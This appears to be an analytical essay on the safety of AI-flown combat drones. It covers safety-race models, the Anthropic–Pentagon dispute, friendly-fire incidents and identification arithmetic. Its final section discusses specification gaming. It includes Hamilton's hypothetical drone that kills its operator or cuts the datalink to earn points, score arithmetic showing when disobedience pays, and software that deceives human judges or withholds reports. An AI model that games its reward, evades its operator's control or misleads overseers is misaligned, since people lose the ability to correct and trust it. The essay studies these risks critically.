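Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

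- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

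The model has two other cases. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
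|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Less enmity between teams and a greater role for skill reduce the danger. Additional teams usually increase it, although they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

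This does not necessarily count against Scharre's advice that states share how they test their systems, because in the model the harm comes from knowing who is ahead.

The model fits drones only in part. It has a single winner, but an air force that fields drones second still has them. The harm would also be shared unequally, because China would benefit if American drones attacked American fighters. A government therefore has more reason for caution than the teams in the model. On the other hand, real officials, unlike those teams, do not know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds. The model shows that a dangerous race can arise without anyone being foolish, but it contains no data about air forces, so it cannot show whether such a race is happening.

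### When fielding now pays

A simpler calculation shows where the two camps disagree. Suppose that a sound system fielded now is worth +10 to a state, a faulty one costs 40, and waiting costs 5. These numbers are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty. The expected value of fielding it now is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50*p*.

Fielding now is better than waiting if 10 − 50*p* is greater than −5, that is, if *p* is below 30%. If a rival's hurry raises the loss from waiting from 5 to 20, *p* only has to be below 60%.

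Suppose a system is as likely to be faulty as sound. Before the rival hurried, the state would have waited and lost 5. Now it fields the system and expects to lose 15, because it would lose 20 by waiting. The decision is correct, but the state is worse off than before, and its pilots are flying beside drones that may be faulty. If the rival makes the same calculation, both states lose, as Scharre feared.

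Changing the cost of a fault matters as much as changing the cost of waiting:

| Cost of waiting | Cost of a faulty system | Field now if the chance of a fault is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 30% |
| 20 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 15 | 60% |
| 20 | 140 | 20% |

Supporters of speed think the harm from waiting is large, because a war over Taiwan could start before the drones arrive. They also expect quick software updates to limit the harm from a fault. Critics answer that a mistake in shared mission software could affect the whole fleet, which would raise the harm from a fault far above 40.

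The two camps also disagree about *p*, which depends partly on how much the drone is tested. The rivalry that raises the threshold can also raise *p*, because cutting tests to field the drone sooner leaves more faults undiscovered. A manager who considers only the higher threshold will field the drone too early.

The calculation leaves out a middle course, in which an air force could put a few drones into service under tight restrictions while it continued testing. This would limit the damage from a fault and provide some capability if war came.

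### Whether a lead would last

Waiting does serious harm only if a rival that gets ahead stays ahead for long enough to matter. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) doubted that it would. He criticised what he called the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a state must give up safety oversight to win a race in AI, and wrote that it falsely promises a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security.

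He reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which is evidence against a lasting lead. If advantages disappear that quickly, a state gains little by dropping its safeguards. This argument is somewhat persuasive for mission autonomy, because software is easy to copy or steal. It is less persuasive for whole aircraft, because a rival also needs factories, engines and trained crews. Even a short lead could also decide a war that started while it lasted.

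Abiri also argued that good rules speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and cited companies whose governance frameworks had streamlined development. This argument is weaker for weapons testing, which takes up aircraft, test ranges and months of work however good the rules are. His security examples are information warfare, biological weapons and future AI beyond human control, none of which resembles a drone colliding with a fighter. The pattern in his title still applies, in which each country removes safeguards because it expects the other to do so, and both become more vulnerable.

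### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, argued in public about whether an AI system was ready for use in autonomous weapons and who should decide. Anthropic makes the large language model Claude, which is not one of the programs competing to fly CCAs, so the dispute matters here for the general question of readiness.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its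 restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January memorandum then required similar wording in the department's AI contracts.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not rule out such weapons for the future, and said that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

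A CCA that fires only when a human operator decides is not fully autonomous by that definition, so Amodei's objection would not cover the drones as the Air Force describes them. His statement also contains no test results, and without them outsiders cannot judge how unreliable the models are.

The government answered that the decision was not Anthropic's to make. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that the department must have access to the models "for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the meeting three days earlier, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend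 to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave a practical reason for refusing the restrictions. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in battle could hardly wait for such a call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage restrictions.

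The two sides were largely answering different questions. Hegseth was right that a supplier's contract is an odd place to set national policy on weapons, and Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a system can perform a lawful task badly. The government's position is reassuring only if its own testers can find out what a system cannot do, and Hegseth's cuts to the operational testing office make that less certain.

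### The designation and the court cases

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect sensitive systems.

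In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, leaving the department dependent on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". His warning resembles the critics' argument about dependence, except that the threat comes from the supplier rather than the enemy. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The California court found it undisputed that the company could not access, change or shut down a deployed model.

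Other official actions were hard to reconcile with the memorandum. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In California, the judge provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary".

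On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent.

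The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court had given that episode little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

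Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said of Claude at a hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The company feared that the model would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse an order. A drone flying beside a crewed fighter could endanger the pilot either way, by firing at a friendly aircraft or failing to defend one.

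On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction remains in force, but the appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic's products from its contracts.

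Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to revisit its ruling on a defense supply risk ban, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other suppliers come to fear such punishment, they may say less about what their systems cannot do, and officials deciding whether to field a weapon would then underestimate the chance of a fault.

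## Whether the drones can recognise friendly aircraft and keep clear of them

A CCA could harm a friendly crewed fighter by flying into it or by helping the drone's operator shoot at it. To avoid a collision, the drone needs to know only where the other aircraft is and where it is about to go, but the drone and its operator need to know whose aircraft it is to avoid shooting at a friendly one. A drone can be good at one task and bad at the other, so flying safely in formation is not evidence that it can safely carry missiles.

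### How crews and computers identify an aircraft

Aircraft use coded radio signals called identification friend or foe (IFF) to show that they are friendly. When a fighter's radar detects another aircraft, the fighter automatically sends a challenge, and the other aircraft's transponder replies with a code. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), Western forces change the codes at set times, so an enemy cannot keep using a recorded reply.

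A correct reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer correctly because its transponder has broken down, because its crew has switched the transponder off by accident, or because either the interrogator or the transponder does not have the current codes loaded.

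Friendly forces also report their positions to each other over a datalink such as Link 16, which connects American ships and fighters. Each receiver displays the reports as tracks, which are running estimates of an aircraft's position and heading. The method fails if the network goes down or if a computer cannot match a reported position to what its own radar has detected. In the second case, one friendly aircraft may appear as two, one of them unidentified.

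Radar and infrared sensors can help identify an aircraft that sends no signal, using software that compares its radar echo or heat image with those of known types. But an aircraft looks different from different angles and distances, and stealth aircraft reflect very little radar energy. Knowing the type may not show whose aircraft it is, since several countries fly the same fighters. People also misidentify aircraft by eye. In 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, even though the pilots had checked visually what they were, as the defence news site TWZ recalled in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s triple friendly fire shootdown gets stranger by the day*.

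Planners give returning aircraft set routes, heights and speeds. An aircraft that follows them is probably friendly, but an enemy could copy the pattern. A damaged friendly fighter may have to abandon it and take the shortest way home. The drone's software must also judge correctly whether an aircraft is following the pattern.

### Why an accurate classifier can still be dangerous

Suppose 900 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft pass through an area, and a program that labels each one friendly or hostile is right 99% of the time for both groups. It labels 9 friendly and 99 enemy aircraft hostile, so 9 of its 108 "hostile" labels are wrong, or about 8%. A pilot who knew only the accuracy figure might expect 1% of them to be wrong.

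If *f* is the share of aircraft that are friendly and *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the share of hostile labels that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *a*) / [*f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *f*)*a*].

With accuracy fixed at 99%, the result depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky:

| Aircraft present | Friends labelled hostile | Enemies labelled hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
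|---|---|---|---|
| 100 friendly, 900 enemy | 1 | 891 | 0.1% |
| 900 friendly, 100 enemy | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 990 friendly, 10 enemy | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 4,000 friendly, 1 enemy | 40 | 0.99 | 98% |

The bottom row uses a real ratio, which the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calculated for American air defences in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and the defenders engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. For a CCA, the ratio could change greatly during a single flight. It might see mostly enemies far ahead of the fighters and almost none near its own base, so the same "hostile" label would be much less reliable on the way home.

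A second check can greatly reduce the number of friendly aircraft mislabelled as hostile. Suppose it is also 99% accurate, and an operator may fire only if both checks indicate an enemy. If their mistakes are independent, the second check correctly identifies 99% of the friends that the first one mislabelled. On average, 0.09 friends are still labelled hostile, against about 98 enemies, so fewer than one hostile label in 1,000 is wrong. However, about two enemies escape instead of one.

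Real checks are seldom independent. Two programs may rely on the same radar track, and crowded skies or jamming make most methods less reliable at the same time. If the second check also mislabels half of the friendly aircraft that the first check mislabels, 4.5 are still labelled hostile. That is 50 times as many as with independent checks, and about 4% of hostile labels are wrong. Two drones running the same mission software may agree only because they share a fault.

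### The Patriot and the British Tornado

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In Iraq in 2003 its task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

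The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures and had just begun its descent. Patriot software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. According to the British inquiry, that picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.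 If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado did not answer Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission.

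The software treated the missing transponder reply as one sign of a missile, and the crew then took the same missing reply as confirmation. Both checks therefore depended on one transponder, and both failed when it broke.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. CENTCOM blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is more convincing, because narrower criteria, the missing codes or a better radio connection might each have saved the Tornado despite the problem with its transponder.

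### The Patriot and the American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reported that he was 30.

Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier when the battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. The crew notified the Information Coordination Center, the next level of command, but it also designated the jet's path as a missile track and so did not catch the error. These details come from a press report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, on CENTCOM's findings. The Army's own inquiry reports are classified, so what this crew could see is less clear than in the Tornado case.

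The most informative public analysis is *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, a human-factors specialist at the Army Research Laboratory who had read inquiry documents and interviewed people involved with the Patriot. Hawley wrote that the system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Earlier operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later upgrades, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it.

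Crews had little practice at catching such errors. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the sky (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". That was true, but it could not protect the aircraft that the Patriot's software had labelled as missiles.

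Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,500. That rate is low, but the crews rarely fired, and two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A CCA programme could likewise report very few mistakes per flight even if a large share of its shots were at the wrong aircraft.

### What the inquiries recommended

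The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer cooperation between the people who plan routes and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that the cockpit warning came on for every kind of IFF failure.

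The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, set up safe return corridors for aircraft, and improve data sharing between air defence systems. It also called for more operator control over the Patriot, with changes to its software, displays and training. Hawley's team had recommended much the same, including greater crew expertise.

Testing had revealed both the Mode 4 fault and the misclassification problem before the war, but the people who could have fixed them or warned the crews did too little. The Board wrote that Mode 4's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because many exercises had shown it, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. It therefore matters who has the authority to keep a CCA out of service when testers find a fault like these.

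The American defence specialists Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) apply the Patriot cases to CCAs in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*. They attribute the shootdowns partly to excessive trust in the system, a form of automation bias. They complain that the Army still judges Patriot units' readiness only by how their equipment is maintained and replaced. They propose giving CCA commanders a rating of the data that drive the drones' decisions, including their security and whether the drone can detect deception. Such a rating might have drawn attention to the missing Mode 1 codes, but it would not have revealed that the software's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad.

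Because a CCA has nobody on board, commanders can tell its operator to hold fire when in doubt and accept that they may lose the drone. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, by contrast, believed that a missile was about to hit them. The drone loses most of this advantage when it is defending a crewed fighter, because the pilot may die if the operator waits.

### Keeping clear of the fighter

In 2025 Col. Derek Brannon, who directs the US Marine Corps' group for planning its future aviation, said the service still had "a lot to learn" about flying a drone beside an F-35 without the two "hitting each other". He was speaking about CCAs at a Marine Corps exposition, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). The Marines were then experimenting with a few XQ-58A Valkyries, an older type of drone than the Air Force's CCAs.

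Existing "sense and avoid" systems do not solve the problem, because their makers designed them mostly for controlled airspace, where aircraft fly predictably. A fighter in combat turns suddenly. Suppose that it accelerates sideways at 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity, and that the drone is working from data *t* seconds old. The fighter will then be

½ × 50 × *t*² metres

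from where the drone expects it to be. The error is 25 metres after one second, 100 metres after two and 225 metres after three. A drone flying 100 metres away, on the side towards which the fighter turns, could lose its whole safety margin in two seconds.

Engineers can reduce the delay by having the fighter transmit its position and intended path continuously, but this makes safety depend on the datalink. In 2024 the Air Force announced that the X-62A, an experimental AI-flown jet, had fought a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, but the two aircraft had exchanged data throughout. Commanders can also order more spacing, but drones that fly farther from the fighter are less able to protect it.

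The number of aircraft matters too. When four fighters fly with three drones each, any of the 12 drones could collide with any of the four fighters, which makes 48 possible pairs. The F-22 test of October 2026 had only one such pair.

Since Brannon spoke, both American CCA types have flown with crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described increasingly realistic demonstrations but said real teaming trials were still ahead. On 26 October 2026 several CCAs flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

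A Valkyrie had already flown with an F-16 in a test when Brannon spoke, according to TWZ. The 2026 flights extended such tests to the Air Force's CCAs, but they do not show how much risk remains. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft flew in October or which types they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres the drone flew with the F-22, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, and a gentle formation would be a very different test from a hard turn under simulated attack.

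### How often people make the same mistakes

Human crews also attack their own side. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying, the Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

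*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported that the Navy's investigators found the shootdown entirely avoidable. Link 16 had been getting less reliable for weeks and had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done little about it. People aboard the Gettysburg still believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown" rather than "friendly". After the first report of the attack, nobody on the strike group's watch team ordered a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

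U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (people willing to challenge a wrong decision) on the cruiser. The cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea.

A worse case followed in the 2026 war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March, local time, and that all six crew members had ejected safely. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that a Congressional Research Service tally also listed the three as friendly-fire losses.

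CENTCOM said at the time that it was still investigating the cause. People familiar with the matter blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, but CENTCOM would not comment. In June, Iranian pilots, who had an obvious reason to want credit, claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*).

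It is also unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* quotes a former US fighter pilot who said that, even if they were off, this was "not a basis to engage", because the Kuwaiti pilot should also have looked for hostile intent. A CCA would need an equivalent rule, and its sensors would have to distinguish hostile intent from an ordinary turn.

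### Whether drones need only do better than people

Supporters of early deployment can reply that a drone need not be perfect, only less dangerous than the people who would otherwise do the job. This argument has some merit, because after the Gettysburg and Kuwait shootdowns it can't be assumed that machines would be less safe than people. An air force that rejected a drone because it might make mistakes would lose more of its own aircraft if the crews it relied on instead made more of them.

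But the human record also reflects faults in equipment. The crews of the Patriot battery and the Gettysburg relied on radars, transponders and networks that failed or gave them wrong information. A CCA that uses the same IFF and datalinks will have many of the same faults. For now the operator also decides whether to fire, so the useful comparison is between a pilot with drones and a pilot without them. Drones with better sensors might help the pilot identify a distant aircraft, or they might supply several wrong labels at once.

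Friendly fire depends on the number of shots as well as the rate of mistakes. If drones make half as many mistakes per shot as pilots but fire three times as many shots as pilots would have, they will cause 50% more friendly fire. Commanders might accept that if the extra shots destroyed enough enemy aircraft to save more of their own than were lost to the extra mistakes, but they could not judge this from the error rate alone.

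An average error rate can also hide mistakes that occur together. Every drone with the same mission software could mislabel the same friendly fighter from the same angle, and the fault can recur across the fleet until engineers find it. Human errors can cluster too, as the three losses over Kuwait suggest, but one pilot's misjudgement does not automatically spread to other cockpits.

Suppliers' figures do not yet allow a comparison of how well drones and human pilots recognise friendly aircraft. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's AI pilot won 99.9% of its engagements, which he called "superhuman". But a program could win nearly every engagement and still mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, because winning fights and recognising friends are different skills.

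The human standard is also harder to beat in avoiding collisions. Fighter pilots routinely fly in close formation, and they can usually anticipate one another because they have trained together and planned the flight together. To match them, a drone would have to stay clear of other aircraft through thousands of ordinary flights as well as in combat, including flights on which the fighter pilot did something unplanned.

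## Whether a drone's own objective could lead it to attack its side

A drone could identify every aircraft correctly and still endanger its own side if engineers had trained its software towards the wrong objective. The best-known illustration is a story a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 about a drone that killed its operator to score more points. He later said it never happened, but the reasoning is sound, and researchers have seen trained software do similar things in games and simulations.

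### Colonel Hamilton's story

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites (Robinson and Bridgewater, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). A human operator made the final decision on each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so each refusal kept it from earning points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. He said that when the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

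Many people shared the story as an account of a real test. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the correction, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

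Hamilton's story about a drone that turned on its operator is an invented example and provides no evidence about how any real drone behaves. His original words, "We were training it in simulation", sound like a first-hand account, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where he commanded a test group. But Hamilton would have known about such a test, and he said that the Air Force had never run one.

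Hamilton retracted his account of the events but said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome", according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. Simple arithmetic shows why the outcome is plausible.

### How a score can reward disobedience

Suppose a drone can reach ten targets and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but its operator vetoes three of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator at the start and can then attack without approval, it destroys all ten targets and earns 100.

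Engineers might respond by subtracting 50 points if the drone kills its operator. Killing the operator would then earn only 50 points, which is less than the drone would earn by obeying. But the drone could also block the operator's commands by cutting the datalink, which would still earn 100 points because the engineers set no penalty for it.

Even the penalty for killing the operator works only in some conditions. Let *N* be the number of targets, *r* the points for each, *v* the share that the operator vetoes and *P* the penalty. Obeying earns *Nr*(1 − *v*), and killing the operator earns *Nr* − *P*. Killing the operator therefore pays whenever

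*P* < *Nrv*.

A penalty that works in a short exercise can fail on a longer mission. In the example, *Nrv* is 30, so a penalty of 50 is enough. With 20 targets, *Nrv* rises to 60, and the drone again scores more by killing the operator (150 points) than by obeying (140). The same thing happens with ten targets if a more cautious operator vetoes 60% of them, because obeying then earns only 40 points and killing the operator earns 50.

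Engineers could make the penalty enormous, but it would still cover only the acts they had thought of.

Ordinary trial and error could lead a drone to attack its operator, even if it has no feelings about the operator. Hamilton described the system as "realising" that the operator was in the way, but it would not need to realise anything. The program receives points only in training, and in flight it repeats what scored well there. A program of this kind can learn to attack its operator only if the simulator includes an operator it can attack, and if the vetoes stop after the attack.

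### What rewarding only approved targets would fix

A better fix is to award points only for targets the operator has approved. A drone that cuts the link at the start then receives no approvals and earns no points.

| What the drone does | 10 points for any target | The same, with 50 points off for killing the operator | 10 points for approved targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
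| Kills the operator at the start | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Cuts the datalink at the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |

This removes the incentive in Hamilton's story, but the drone still scores higher when the operator approves more targets, and would score 100 if the operator approved all ten. The operator relies heavily on the drone's sensors, so the software could learn to view objects from angles that make them look hostile, or to withhold details that would raise doubts.

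*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot claw and judged how well it was grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

Software can also influence people without giving them false information. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, was trained not to state false plans, but it sometimes sent no message when an honest one would have hurt its position. A drone could similarly mislead its operator by sending accurate reports that left out a friendly aircraft.

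The operator could also mistake a friendly fighter for an enemy and approve the attack. The drone would still earn its 10 points, and the score gives the software no incentive to report evidence that the operator is wrong.

Finally, the repaired score has no penalty for collisions. Engineers would have to add one and choose its size, and a size that helps training may look strange as a statement of what matters. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs to fight in a two-dimensional air combat simulation. A fighting program earned between 1 and 2 points for destroying an enemy, lost 2 for destroying a friend, and lost 5 for flying off the map.

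The penalty for leaving the map was therefore two and a half times the penalty for shooting down a friend. The researchers explained that departures from the map might be rare, so the penalty had to be large to affect what the program learned. A program that destroyed two enemies and one friend would finish with between 0 and 2 points, so it could still gain points overall. A separate commander program chose whether each aircraft should attack or escape, and the researchers left friendly kills out of its score. These choices may be reasonable in a study of simulated tactics, but they would be unacceptable in software for an armed drone flying beside a pilot.

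### Trained programs that exploited their scores

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers did not intend. Dharna and colleagues divide it into two overlapping types. In one, the score rewards the wrong thing. In the other, the score may be reasonable, but the program exploits a bug or a missing rule in its simulated world.

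The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a well-known example of a poorly designed score. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they also get points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained to play the game found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more than human players on average.

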